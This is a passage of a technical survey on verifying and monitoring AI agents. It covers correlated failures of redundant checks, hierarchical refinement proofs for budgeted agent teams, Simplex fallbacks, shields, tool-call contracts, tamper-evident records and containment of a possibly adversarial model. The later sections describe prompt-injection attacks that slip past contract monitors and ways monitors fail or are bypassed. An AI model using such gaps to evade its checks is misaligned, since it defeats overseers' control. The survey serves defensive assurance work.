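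Redundancy still helped. On average, single programs failed on 387 of the million cases, while groups of three that decided by majority vote failed on 131. But one bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounted for more than half of the single-program total, and the other two programs in a group could easily outvote it. The remaining 47 programs averaged about 173 failures, so voting improved only modestly on a typical program. Almost a third of the groups still failed on some cases.

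*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve language models on 224 programming problems. After programs that failed basic tests were discarded, 88 per cent of single programs were fully correct, compared with 91 per cent of groups of five that voted. This improvement was 44 per cent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed, and the figure fell to 24 per cent when all five programs came from the same model. Asking the models for unconventional solutions made almost no difference. The failures overlapped most on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, where a designer would want a second channel to help.

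Language models also share mistakes when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Nogueira and colleagues, however, found that stronger models had more distinctive failures in code, so it is unclear whether redundancy will become more or less useful as models improve.

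A vote can even do worse than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but voting can't identify which one. None of these experiments tested safety checks on a working agent, so their figures can't be applied to the three layers. But given these results, anyone who wants to multiply failure probabilities needs to show that the failures are independent.

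### Estimating the probabilities, and estimating them again

The standard formulas for estimating a failure rate assume independent observations, but each step an agent takes depends on the steps before it. Suppose an agent completes 100 runs of 100 steps each without a failure. If all 10,000 steps were independent, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.03 per cent per step. But if a misunderstanding at the start can spoil a whole run, there are only 100 independent observations, and the upper bound is about 3 per cent per run.

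Counting whole runs avoids this mistake, but runs may also be related, for instance because they involve the same customer. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines whether assuming independence really makes reliability claims too optimistic. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) derives conservative bounds that allow for an assessor's doubts about independence. According to the three-layer proposal, no known method can handle changing behaviour, several different layers and a shared language model at once. The proposal describes its bounds as a target for certification and not yet as usable certificates.

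The chances that the estimates are wrong add up, just as the failure probabilities do. If each of three estimates has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are right may be as low as 85 per cent. Making up for this takes relatively few extra runs. About 300 independent runs without a failure support a success probability of at least 0.99 for one layer with 95 per cent confidence. To support the same probability for each of twenty layers, with 95 per cent confidence that all twenty estimates are right, about 600 such runs per layer are enough.

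When the shop replaces its language model, the contracts keep their wording but the old probabilities no longer apply. The simple bound needs new figures only for the layers whose behaviour changes, which means every layer if they all share the model. The chain rule requires more remeasurement because p_O|U depends on which plans the user layer lets through, so even an improvement to that layer can change it. Hunter's bound needs new joint failure rates as well.

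*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) presents a conservative method for using an old system's record as evidence about a replacement that is supposed to be better. A simple calculation shows the basic idea. If assessors are 95 per cent sure that the old model failed in at most one run in 1,000, and 90 per cent sure that the new one is no worse, they can be at least 85 per cent sure that the new one meets the same limit. The 90 per cent is difficult to justify for a language model, because a new model may have a better average score and still misread a kind of letter that the old one handled correctly.

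## Verifying nested systems level by level

The shop's refund agent might be part of a customer-service system, which is itself part of a company-wide system. Engineers can verify a small group of components once, write a specification of its behaviour, and use the whole group as one component of a larger group. At each level, they check a parent only against the specifications of its immediate children. If they had to check every component against the rules of every level, nesting would bring back the work they divided the system to avoid.

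*AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (Gopinath, 2026) develops a theory of this kind and applies it to teams of AI agents. The theory builds on a model of parallel computation that Gopinath and his colleagues published in 1988. It extends contract refinement to components that act at different rates, such as a worker that makes several payments between two reviews by its supervisor.

### Objects and clocks

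Every component in the theory is an *object*, which has a state and four further parts:

- The *invariant* I(s) is a condition that every state s must meet.
- The *transition law* D(s, s′) limits how the state may change from s to s′ in one step.
- The *vote* V(s, s′) determines which proposed steps the object accepts.
- The *inner moves* N(s, s′) are changes the object makes by itself between steps.

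An object is *faithful* if, whenever its invariant holds, every step it accepts obeys its law and preserves the invariant, and every inner move also preserves the invariant.

A parent connects several objects through a *logical clock*, which counts steps rather than seconds. The parent adds a condition Q on the children's combined state, a condition P on their combined steps, and a rule U about when a child may step alone. In a *joint step*, every child accepts its part of the change, P holds, and the clocks of the parent and all the children advance by one. In a *separate step*, one child accepts a change, the parent permits it, and only that child's clock advances. A child's clock therefore advances at least as often as its parent's.

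Gopinath's main example is a supervisor and two AI workers with a shared budget of 10. The supervisor keeps a record of which workers have autonomy and what spending it last signed for, and it signs only for totals of up to 5. The parent enforces these rules:

| Rule | In the team |
|---|---|
| Q, on states | Total spending is at most 10 |
| P, on joint steps | The supervisor's signed record matches the new spending, and the total is at most 10 |
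| U, on separate steps | A worker with autonomy may spend alone if the total stays within 10; the supervisor may withdraw autonomy alone but not grant it |

In one session, a joint step lets worker A spend 2 and gives worker B autonomy. Worker B then spends 6 alone. The parent permits this because the total of 8 is within the budget, although the supervisor would not have approved that total. The supervisor then withdraws B's autonomy. The team's clock has advanced once and B's twice. The team kept to its budget throughout, but the supervisor's record still shows a total of 2.

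### From local checks to the whole hierarchy

To state the theorem, Gopinath defines refinement using a map from an object's detailed states to the simpler states of its specification. The map must take states that satisfy the object's invariant to states that satisfy the specification's invariant, and steps the object accepts to steps the specification accepts. Inner moves must either map to inner moves of the specification or leave the simpler state unchanged.

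According to the theorem, a hierarchy of any depth is faithful and refines the specification at its root if it meets two local obligations:

- Each component without children is faithful and refines its own specification.
- Each parent, checked with specifications in place of its children, preserves Q in every joint step and every inner move. It also refines the specification it presents to the level above.

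The proof is by induction, starting at the bottom of the hierarchy. A worker's specification describes only its spending, which may change only during a step. To meet the first obligation, engineers must show that the worker's private work, such as drafting or planning, doesn't change its recorded spending.

They then check the parent against these specifications. If the total is at most 10, it can change in four ways:

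1. In a joint step, P requires the new total to be at most 10.
2. When a worker steps alone, U requires the same.
3. When the supervisor withdraws autonomy, spending stays the same.
4. When a worker does something in private, its specification rules out any change in spending.

The budget therefore holds after every change. This check used specifications, so the proof must still extend the result to the real workers. Each worker refines its specification, which means that everything it does either corresponds to one of these four changes or leaves the simpler state unchanged, so the real team cannot exceed the budget either.

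The team has its own invariant, law, vote and inner moves, so it is also an object. It refines the specification "total spending is at most 10". Engineers can repeat the argument for a department with two such teams without considering the workers again. Gopinath also proves a version of the budget result that assumes nothing about how the workers behave, provided their spending can change only through the parent's procedure.

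In another of his examples, at most one worker in a tree may hold a shared resource. The specification of each subtree is a single yes/no value for whether the resource is held there, which may change from yes to no between steps but not from no to yes. A parent with two children has only four combinations to check, and the same check covers every parent at every depth. By contrast, a tree of depth 10 has 1,024 workers and about 10^308 combinations of who holds the resource. The saving is large because every parent has the same rule and one yes/no value is enough to describe everything below it.

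### What autonomy costs the parent

Only a child's immediate parent can prevent it from stepping alone, so the invariants of all higher levels must hold after any such step the child may take.

Suppose a department has two teams, each with a spending limit of 10. A department limit of 20 will always hold, but a limit of 15 might not. If both teams have spent 7, a worker with autonomy can raise its team's total to 10 and the department's to 17 without breaking its team's rules. Engineers would discover this when they tried to prove that the department's parent preserves its condition. They could lower the team limits to 7 and 8, or remove autonomy inside the teams so that every payment is a step of the whole team and needs the department's permission. Giving workers more freedom thus requires either weaker guarantees above them or tighter limits on what they can do.

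The parent's information must also stay valid between its steps. If a team reports its running total to the department, a worker's separate payment makes the last report wrong. Gopinath therefore counts a team as a closed unit only if its inner moves leave its published information unchanged. The last signed total would meet this condition, but in the session above it is 2 when the team has spent 8. The department can use it as a record of what the supervisor approved, but not as a measure of current spending.

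Rules about change over time are easy to get wrong for the same reason. To check the rule "Spending may rise by at most 3 between reviews", the parent has to store the spending from the previous joint step and compare the current spending with it. Comparing only the states just before and after a joint step would miss B's separate payment of 6, because the state before the step already includes it.

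Withdrawing autonomy also has limits. It does not undo a payment, and it works only if the withdrawal passes the supervisor's own voting rule. If a department stops a team from taking steps on its own, workers inside the team can still do so, because their permission comes from the team.

*AGENTCAP* (2026) describes a stricter scheme in which an agent can delegate only a restricted version of its own authority. Software checks every link in the chain, from the agent making the request back to the original grant, and the request fails if any link has been revoked. This requires more checks at runtime, but it lets someone several levels up stop an agent directly. *SentinelAgent* (2026) reports a model check of 2.7 million states that found no case in which delegation increased an agent's authority. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes narrowing authority at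 each step as an intuition shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus. Narrowing alone does not limit total spending, because an agent with a limit of 10 could give two helpers limits of 10 each, and together they could spend 20.

### Required and permitted behaviour

The refinement theorem restricts what a system may do, but a system can satisfy any such restriction by doing nothing. If the supervisor rejects every change, the team's spending stays at zero and never exceeds the budget. Gopinath therefore asks for two bounds:

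L_min ⊆ L_system ⊆ L_max.

Here L_system is the set of traces the system can produce, L_max is the set it is allowed to produce, and L_min is the set it must be able to produce. If L_min includes a trace in which worker A spends 2 with the supervisor's approval, the team that refuses everything meets the upper bound, L_max, but not the lower bound, L_min. Gopinath confirms this in Lean with an object that meets the safety obligations but can never take a step.

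To prove the lower bound, engineers must find, for each required trace, a sequence of steps that every component would accept. In the theory's procedure for carrying out such steps, each component prepares a tentative new state and reports whether it is ready to advance, and the root then makes all the changes at once. Gopinath proves that this procedure, using only joint steps, can produce every finite sequence the votes allow and no others.

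This shows only that the system *can* do something useful. The theorem doesn't rule out a worker proposing the payment too late or never proposing it. Proving that a task eventually gets done requires further assumptions, for example about scheduling and whether the necessary tools are available.

Test results can also be good on one bound and bad on the other. In one test in *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the model GPT-5.4 mini attempted 43 tasks, such as editing files and documents, while a program called AgentSpec checked its actions against a set of rules. The model avoided violations on 93 per cent of the tasks but did not complete any task without a violation.

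### Checked theory and proposed architecture

Lean has checked the definitions of objects and clocks, the refinement theorem, the commit procedure and the budget example. These proofs are about a mathematical model. Gopinath proposes to apply them by running separate copies of Lean alongside the components. Each copy would check its own component's proposed steps, and a verified protocol would connect the copies and combine their results. The system could also keep a ledger of every change and the evidence for it, so auditors could recheck the changes later.

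Nobody has yet proved that such a distributed system would match the model. A proof would have to cover messages that arrive late or refer to an old state, computers that crash halfway through a change, and tools that affect the outside world without going through the parent. Gopinath suggests starting with a prototype that has one parent and two children. His paper contains no measurements from a deployed system, so it doesn't show how long the checks would take or how often they would block useful work.

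He and colleagues measure a simpler kind of nesting. In their system, a language model writes a plan for a task, such as cancelling an airline booking and refunding the customer, and an automated verifier checks the plan before the agent uses any tools. The model can build the plan from sub-plans that have already passed verification. The verifier treats each sub-plan as a single action with a contract and does not recheck its steps.

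With sub-plans, 65 of 68 plans passed verification within the allowed number of attempts, compared with 38 of 60 when the model wrote each plan in one piece. The share that passed on the first attempt rose from 23 to 49 per cent. These figures exclude the work of preparing the sub-plans, which is worthwhile only if agents reuse them many times.

Better plans did not guarantee better behaviour, because the agent could depart from them. With sub-plans added, GPT-5.4 mini completed 50 per cent of tasks without a violation, up from 46 per cent, but total violations rose from 10 to 12. Violations fell to zero only when the researchers added a program that blocks forbidden actions. This result covers only the rules the program enforces, and the researchers had to correct some rules and add missing ones while auditing the results.

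### Changing rules and adding components

A proof about a hierarchy assumes that the rules stay fixed, but companies change their rules. Gopinath proposes giving each version of the system its own assumptions, proof and pair of bounds. The bounds for a new version apply to what can happen next, given everything that has happened so far, so a new version can't erase an earlier violation.

Suppose the company lowers the team's budget from 10 to 6 after the workers have spent 8. The new invariant is false from the start, so the induction has no valid base case. The team must first recover 2, or the new rule must allow the existing 8 and block further spending. Similarly, if a payment that would raise the total to 10 is pending when the limit drops to 9, the evidence supporting it refers to the old limit, so the system must check the payment again unless the new version explicitly honours earlier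 approvals. Gopinath lists such conditions for changing versions safely but does not prove that any particular procedure meets them.

He does prove a theorem about adding components under fixed rules, which Lean has also checked. A parent may create a child if four conditions hold:

- The child's name is new.
- Its initial state follows the parent's rules for new children.
- The parent's creation rule accepts it.
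- The parent itself has permission to act.

The rules for creating a child must guarantee that it starts in an acceptable state and is compatible with its parent. Existing components keep their states, so their conditions remain true. By induction, the system stays valid however many children it creates.

This partly solves the problem of agents that start helpers during a run, because engineers can prove in advance that any helper meeting the conditions is acceptable. But the theorem covers only individual components and their relations to their parents. In Gopinath's example, each child inherits its parent's full numerical limit, so enforcing a rule about the total would require checking all the siblings together. The theorem also does not cover removing components.

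### Which checks survive a change

The refinement theorem limits how much of a system engineers must recheck after a change. A parent's proof refers only to its children's specifications, so engineers can stop rechecking once they reach a level whose specification has not changed.

| Change | Checks to repeat |
|---|---|
| New code or a new model for a worker, same specification | The worker |
| New specification for a worker | The worker and its parent |
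| New rules for the parent, same specification for the team | The parent |
| New specification for the team | The team's parent and the level above |

*Syntax-driven Incremental Program Verification of Matching Logic Properties* (2026) points out that this approach works when a change affects a single module, but it can't handle changes that cut across modules, and it treats even a small edit as a change to a whole module.

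Ding and Shang (2026), in *Learning to Formulate*, keep finer records by storing definitions, assumptions and proofs in a graph that shows which depend on which. After a change, they recheck only the altered items and everything that depends on them. They prove that this is safe if the graph has no circular dependencies and records every dependency. They also prove that a correct design stays correct if engineers only tighten its constraints. For example, a proof that spending never exceeds 10 still holds if the limit is reduced to 8. However, the lower bound may no longer hold, because the tighter limit could rule out a payment the team must be able to make.

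Ding and Shang tested the method on a chain of five refinements, from the formula for multiplying two matrices down to the memory banks and queues of a chip. When they added the fifth, checking everything again took 92 queries to an automated solver and 958 milliseconds. Reusing earlier proofs reduced this to 27 queries and 381 milliseconds. For seven edits that an AI agent made to a real program, reuse made checking only 1.25 times faster. The edits changed one large item on which much of the proof depended, so most of the saving came from reusing individual queries within it.

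The type of change matters especially for neural networks. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a method that reuses information from earlier queries about the same network. The method could help when a parent system needs a new guarantee from an existing network, but not when developers retrain the network.

Some systems reuse results without a proof that reuse is safe. *Incremental Consistency Execution for Autonomous Intelligent Systems* (2026) ties each earlier result to the versions of the component and its contract. This reduced resource-intensive calls from 1 to 0.18 per change, and at least 98.6 per cent of the renewed results passed an independent check. An error rate of around 1 per cent may be acceptable in a statistical estimate but would invalidate a proof.

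Even a change that preserves a program's behaviour can break its proof. Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, rewrote small Lean programs, checked in Lean that the new versions behaved identically, and then tried the old proofs on them. After structural changes, such as moving code into a helper function, only 4 per cent of the human-written proofs still worked, compared with 13 to 27 per cent of those from specialised AI provers. Nearly all the human-written proofs began by expanding the program's definition, so they depended on how the program was written. A parent's proof avoids this problem if it uses only the specification. Changing a single name repaired 51 of the 54 broken human-written proofs on which the researchers tried this.

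Keeping old proofs may matter less if AI agents can easily write new ones. *VeriPy Source-Preserving Verification and Compatibility Checking for Python Components* (2026) describes a pilot in which agents verified updated components of two Python projects, some with the old proof material and some without. All ten attempts succeeded at the first response, so the old material gave no visible advantage, but two components are too few to settle whether it helps.

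When a component's proof is replaced, the new proof must still establish the specification on which the parent's proof relies. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026), an account of using an AI agent to repair proofs about a memory manager, warns that a silently weakened theorem can pass the proof checker and certify the wrong property. After each repair, engineers should compare the theorem's statement with the original specification.

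## Runtime monitors with a verified fallback

A proof about a neural network no longer applies once developers retrain the network. The *Simplex architecture* avoids this problem because it needs no proof about the network. It combines a complex, unverified controller that performs well (here the network), a simple, verified controller, and a switch between them. The switch is a runtime monitor, a program that watches the running system and intervenes when a specified condition is about to fail. It leaves the complex controller in charge as long as the simple one could still keep the system safe by taking over.

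The simple controller can be very crude. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which stops aircraft from flying into the ground by taking over and performing one fixed manoeuvre, a roll and then a pull upwards. *Certified Control* (2021) points out that the protection depends on the monitor being able to veto the main controller's commands without interference from the rest of the system.

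### The recoverable set

A car one metre from a wall and moving at 20 m/s has not yet hit anything, but no controller can prevent the crash. The switch therefore has to act earlier. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) defines a state as *admissible* if it meets every safety requirement. The *recoverable set* R contains only admissible states, and from any state in R the simple controller keeps the system in R forever.

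Suppose the switch checks the system at intervals of length τ. Let Reach(s, τ) be all the states the system could pass through within one interval, starting from s, whatever the complex controller does. The switch leaves the complex controller in charge only if

Reach(s, τ) ⊆ R.

The safety proof is an induction over the checks. The system starts in R. If the condition holds, the system will still be in R at the next check, whatever the complex controller does. If the condition fails, the simple controller takes over from a state in R and keeps the system there. The proof assumes nothing about the complex controller beyond the physical limits on what it can do, so developers can retrain or replace it without redoing the proof.

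For example, a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. Its learned controller can accelerate at up to 2 m/s², its emergency controller brakes at 8 m/s², and the switch checks the gap every 0.1 s. In the worst case, the learned controller accelerates as hard as it can until the next check:

- The car covers 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 2.01 m.
- Its speed rises to 20 + 2 × 0.1 = 20.2 m/s.
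- From that speed it needs 20.2² / (2 × 8) = 25.50 m to stop.

The total is 27.51 m, so the switch must act before the gap falls below about 27.5 m. Braking immediately would take 25 m, so the wait between checks adds 2.5 m. With only one check per second, the threshold would rise to about 51 m.

The threshold is safe only if the numbers used to calculate it are right. If the sensor can overstate the gap by a metre, the threshold must be a metre higher. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², a car using the 27.5 m threshold could hit the obstacle at about 14 m/s.

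The switch also needs a rule for returning control to the complex controller. If it did this as soon as the condition held again, control could switch back and forth at every check. Mehmood and colleagues wait until the system is far enough inside R that the complex controller can run for several intervals before the switch could need to act again.

Calculating R for a large system can bring back state explosion. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes how to derive each component's switching rule from its contract, without first building a model of the whole system. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues replace the advance proof about the simple controller with checks at runtime. In one of their case studies, neural networks kept groups of F-16 aircraft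 from colliding, although they occasionally produced unsafe commands. The runtime checks require more computation while the system is running, when a late answer may be useless.

### From the model to a real robot

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) required a wheeled robot to stay within 1 m of its path. For each fallback controller, they first found a small region around the path in which the controller reliably converges. They then added states from which the robot provably reaches that region without straying too far. This took about 100 minutes per controller on a laptop. On the robot, each decision took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, within a 50 ms control period.

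To test the switch, the researchers made the unverified controller steer the wrong way. They also varied how far ahead the switch predicted the robot's motion.

| Prediction | Largest deviation, idealised model | Largest deviation, simulator with wheel slip | Largest deviation, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 s) | 0.98 m | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 5 steps | not tested | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
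| 10 steps | not tested | 0.89 m | 1.11 m |
| 15 steps | not tested | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

In the idealised model, predicting one step ahead was enough in all 4,000 runs, as the theory requires. On the real robot it failed badly, because the model left out effects such as wheel slip. Predicting ten steps ahead worked with either of two fallback controllers alone. When the switch could select either one, it failed in 3 of 43 interventions, each time when control passed directly to the faster controller.

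With 15 steps, the robot stayed within the limit in all 70 interventions. The researchers chose these longer predictions by experiment, so the proof does not cover them. If the interventions were independent, 70 successes would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 4 per cent. The switch also kept the robot within 0.42 m of its path with an unverified controller that had learned to imitate recorded driving.

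Even with an accurate model, the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes. If the computer that runs the switch crashes, the protection can stop working.

### Shields for one agent and for several

A Simplex switch takes control away from the learned component, whereas a *shield* leaves it in control but removes unsafe actions from its options before it chooses. This makes shields useful during training, when a learner tries many bad actions.

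For a system with finitely many states, a program can calculate the shield. It starts with every state that does not break the safety rule. It then deletes each state in which every available action might lead outside the remaining set, and repeats this until none are left to delete. The resulting set plays the same role as the recoverable set. In each remaining state, the shield permits only actions that cannot lead outside the set.

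When several agents act at once, the safety of one agent's action may depend on what the others do. A central shield could check every combination of actions, but the agents would need constant communication. Mehmood and colleagues' distributed version of Simplex avoids this by dividing each shared limit in half. If two robots may reduce the distance between them by at most 1 m in a step, each may contribute at most 0.5 m. This is safe if every robot obeys the rule and senses its neighbours accurately, but it forbids one robot from moving 0.8 m towards the other while the other stands still.

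*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses contracts to recover some of the lost options. In its smallest example, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the combination (1, 1) is unsafe. A central shield permits the other three combinations. If each agent has a separate shield that must ensure safety whatever the other agent does, the shields permit only (0, 0), even if (1, 0) would give the team the highest reward. If a contract obliges the second agent always to choose 0, the first agent's shield can permit 1 again.

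The method replaces the joint shield in three stages:

1. A program lists possible contracts, each of which gives every agent one obligation. It keeps a contract only if the obligations together imply the safety rule for the whole team.
2. For each contract, the program looks for a list of permitted actions for every agent such that *every* combination of permitted actions is safe and leaves the team in a state where such lists still exist. If it finds them from the start onwards, it certifies the contract, and each agent's list becomes its local shield.
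3. During training, another program tries the certified contracts and favours those that earn the team the most reward. It changes contracts only between episodes.

The agents' obligations may depend on each other, but an induction over time, like the one for circular contracts, proves that the team stays safe. The agents don't need to communicate during an episode if each can work out its own permitted actions from what it observes.

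The researchers tested the method in six simulated environments. The training times below are averages over three runs of the same learning algorithm.

| Environment | Safety rule | Contracts certified | Hours, no shield | Hours, separate shields | Hours, contract shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | Cars keep a safe gap | 22 of 12,001 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Connector | Reserved routes stay clear | 81 of 4,097 | 0.81 | not possible | 0.88 |
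| Flatland | Trains never deadlock | 337 of 4,097 | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.04 |
| Level-Based Foraging | No failed attempts to load food | 390 of 4,097 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Pressure Plate | The runner always has a way back | 1 of 2 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| RWARE | Idle robots make way for deliveries | 16 of 1,369 | 0.90 | not possible | 0.96 |

In Pressure Plate, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs through to a goal. Separate shields keep the runner away from the doors because a holder could step off at any moment. If a contract obliges the holders to stay on their plates until the runner arrives, the runner can go through. In every case where separate shields were possible, agents with contract shields earned more reward than agents with separate ones, and came close to a centrally controlled team with a central shield.

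Contract shields added at most 10 per cent to training time, not counting the search for contracts. That search still has to consider the joint states of all agents, and each environment had only two or three learning agents. The method thus removes the need for central control at runtime, but state explosion remains a problem at design time.

### Contracts over tool calls

A language-model agent affects the world mainly through tool calls, so a monitor can intervene there. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, which checks each call before the tool runs. Each contract has a guarantee, which restricts the agent's calls, including their order, number and arguments, and an assumption, which describes what the environment must provide, such as valid information from a policy service. ContrAgent reports a broken assumption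 separately from a violation by the agent.

In one example, the guarantee requires approval before any refund and caps refunds at 42 dollars. The agent has obtained approval but proposes a refund of 50 dollars. ContrAgent blocks the call and returns a message that names the contract and gives the reason, so the agent can try something else. For each contract, the program stores only what remains to be satisfied, so the computation needed for a check does not grow with the length of the trace.

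The researchers tested ContrAgent on customer-service tasks in seven fields, such as banking and healthcare. Company policy permitted some of the tasks and forbade others.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | none |
| Policy included in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.91 s |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
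| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

With a weaker model, putting the policy in the prompt blocked only 45 per cent of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98 per cent. But the same contracts caught only about three quarters of the unsafe runs in recordings of 23 models. Most of the missed violations were of rules that the contracts did not cover.

In a test of *prompt injection*, where attackers hide instructions in text that an agent reads, ContrAgent reduced the success rate of attacks on 22 models from 18.0 to 5.3 per cent. This result also came from recorded runs. The contracts used the benchmark's list of legitimate recipients for each task, which a working system would rarely have. In most of the attacks that ContrAgent missed, the agent made no malicious tool call but, for example, wrote what the attacker wanted in its reply.

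ContrAgent's check is weaker than a shield's. A shield permits an action only if the agents can stay safe afterwards whatever the environment does, whereas ContrAgent permits a call unless it finds that no continuation could satisfy the contract. Suppose a contract requires the refund agent to send a payment immediately after cancelling an order. ContrAgent would permit the cancellation even if the payment service were down, because a compliant continuation is still conceivable. Blocking a call is a good fallback when doing nothing is safe, but it can leave a task half finished.

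### Making the record checkable

A company may also need to show afterwards that its monitor worked. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) divides the work among four components so that the agent cannot approve or record its own actions. The planner, which may be a language model, proposes an action. A gateway allows or denies it and signs the decision. An effector, the only component with the credentials to change anything, carries out allowed actions. Before the effector makes each change, a recorder must seal an entry for it. Each entry contains a *hash* of the previous entry, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters that entry's text.

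A separate program then checks five conditions on the record:

- The run began with a valid, signed authorisation that nobody had revoked.
- For every action with an effect, the gateway signed a permission that covers it.
- No action had an effect after a denial in the same branch of the run.
- The signatures, hashes and order of entries are intact.
- The recorded inputs and software versions match those stored for replaying the run.

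Rhodes and Kang prove that a record can pass these checks despite a violation only if someone breaks the cryptography or one of the system's operating assumptions fails. The most important assumption is that every change appears in the record. It holds only if nobody else obtains the effector's credentials and the recorder's signing key stays secret.

In a prototype on one machine, the scheme added about 2.7 ms to each run, an increase of 66 per cent for a single short action but only 4.4 per cent for a batch of 50 in parallel. A record of eight events is 1.1 KB when compressed, although the stored inputs can make it 10 to 100 times larger. The checker rejected every altered record and every attempt to bypass the gateway in 10,000 trials of each kind. Rhodes and Kang acknowledge that this result follows from the design and is little evidence of how the scheme would fare against stronger attackers.

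A valid record also doesn't show that an action was wise. If the authorisation permits harmful refunds, the agent can make them and still produce a valid record. The gateway checks calls against a policy, whereas stricter designs require a proof before each call.

### Layers of monitors

A monitor can itself be too complex to verify. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, therefore propose layers of guards. The guard for an AI component may also use AI, as long as a simpler guard monitors it, and so on down to a layer that engineers can verify by conventional means. Bloomfield and Rushby think this is necessary because testing cannot establish very low failure rates, and nobody understands trained components well enough to supply the missing evidence. They regard proposals for guaranteed safe AI as speculative.

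The model for this design is the nuclear power station. An operational system runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system steers it back if it approaches the edge of its safe range, and a shutdown system stops it if it breaks a safety limit. The safety case depends on the shutdown system. Shutdowns are expensive, and the limitation system makes them rarer.

A self-driving car could have the same structure. Suppose the main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. A simple emergency system would detect only an unidentified obstruction and brake hard at the last moment. A middle layer with its own AI perception might detect the obstruction earlier and change lanes. Nobody needs to prove that the middle layer always works, because the emergency system can still brake when it fails. If dangerous situations arose once in 1,000 hours and the middle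 layer resolved 99 per cent of them, the emergency system would have to act only once in 100,000 hours.

Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight such architectures and prefer those with a conventional guard at the bottom. Their most elaborate version has several bottom guards, each for different conditions, such as radar with emergency braking for dense traffic and cameras with speed control for motorways. Another component recognises the conditions and selects the guard, and engineers must verify this component too.

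### Where monitors fail

Layers give little protection if they all depend on the same faulty perception. In Arizona in 2018, an Uber test car's sensors detected a pedestrian more than five seconds before the car hit and killed her. The software kept changing her classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and never correctly predicted her path. A monitor that relied on the same software would have had the same problem. Monitors are more reliable when conventional sensors can measure what they need to check. An ordinary navigation system, for example, can detect whether a drone has left its permitted airspace.

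Even perfect sensors can detect a danger too late. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 15 m ahead, the car in the braking example cannot stop in time from 20 m/s. It could stop only if it were passing the van at about 14.5 m/s or less, so the monitor must account for pedestrians who may be hidden from the sensors.

Some systems have no safe fallback, and others have one that covers only some dangers. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and a stationary car can be a hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests in which automatic emergency braking helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at junctions. Designers of general-purpose AI don't know how it will eventually be used, so they can't list the dangers a fallback would have to cover.

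Monitors can also conflict. One might forbid hard braking because a lorry is close behind, while another requires it because of an obstacle ahead. Before the agent starts, ContrAgent looks for contracts that can't all be satisfied together, but this doesn't rule out conflicts that arise only in certain situations. In a layered system, the main controller may have to avoid a safe manoeuvre because it would trigger the emergency brakes. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that engineers must design the layers together, while keeping them different enough not to share faults.

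Finally, a monitor can intervene so often that the system becomes useless. The language model that judged each tool call blocked 98 per cent of forbidden tasks, but the agent then completed only 24 per cent of the permitted ones. Jäger and colleagues' robot briefly and needlessly switched to its fallback when its planned path was updated. Designers can reduce false alarms by making the monitor less sensitive, but then it may miss real dangers or react to them too late.

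## Verifying the software boundary around an agent

A bug in a monitor that checks tool calls can let a forbidden call through. But the monitor is conventional software, far smaller than the model, so engineers can try to prove it correct. Moon and Varshney (2026) base a safety guarantee on such a proof in *Containment Verification*. They verify the *agentic framework*, the program that turns a language model's output into file reads, tool calls and other effects, and they assume nothing about the model. They compare this approach to a nuclear reactor whose control rods drop under gravity when active control is lost.

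### An unconstrained model

The framework accepts only *typed actions*, each of which must match an action type from a fixed list with declared arguments. Anything else the model writes has no effect. The refund agent's list might contain ReadFile(path), FindOrder(number), RequestApproval(order, amount) and SendPayment(order, amount).

Moon and Varshney use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. They represent the model as a procedure with no body, so the verifier must account for every action the model could return. This technique is called *havoc*. A proof obtained this way holds whether the model behaves well, obeys instructions hidden in a customer's letter, or deliberately tries to get around the software boundary.

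An agent's action is only a request to the framework. The framework responds with a *boundary event*, such as opening a file or sending a payment, or "no effect" if it refuses. The proof restricts these events, but the model can still request anything.

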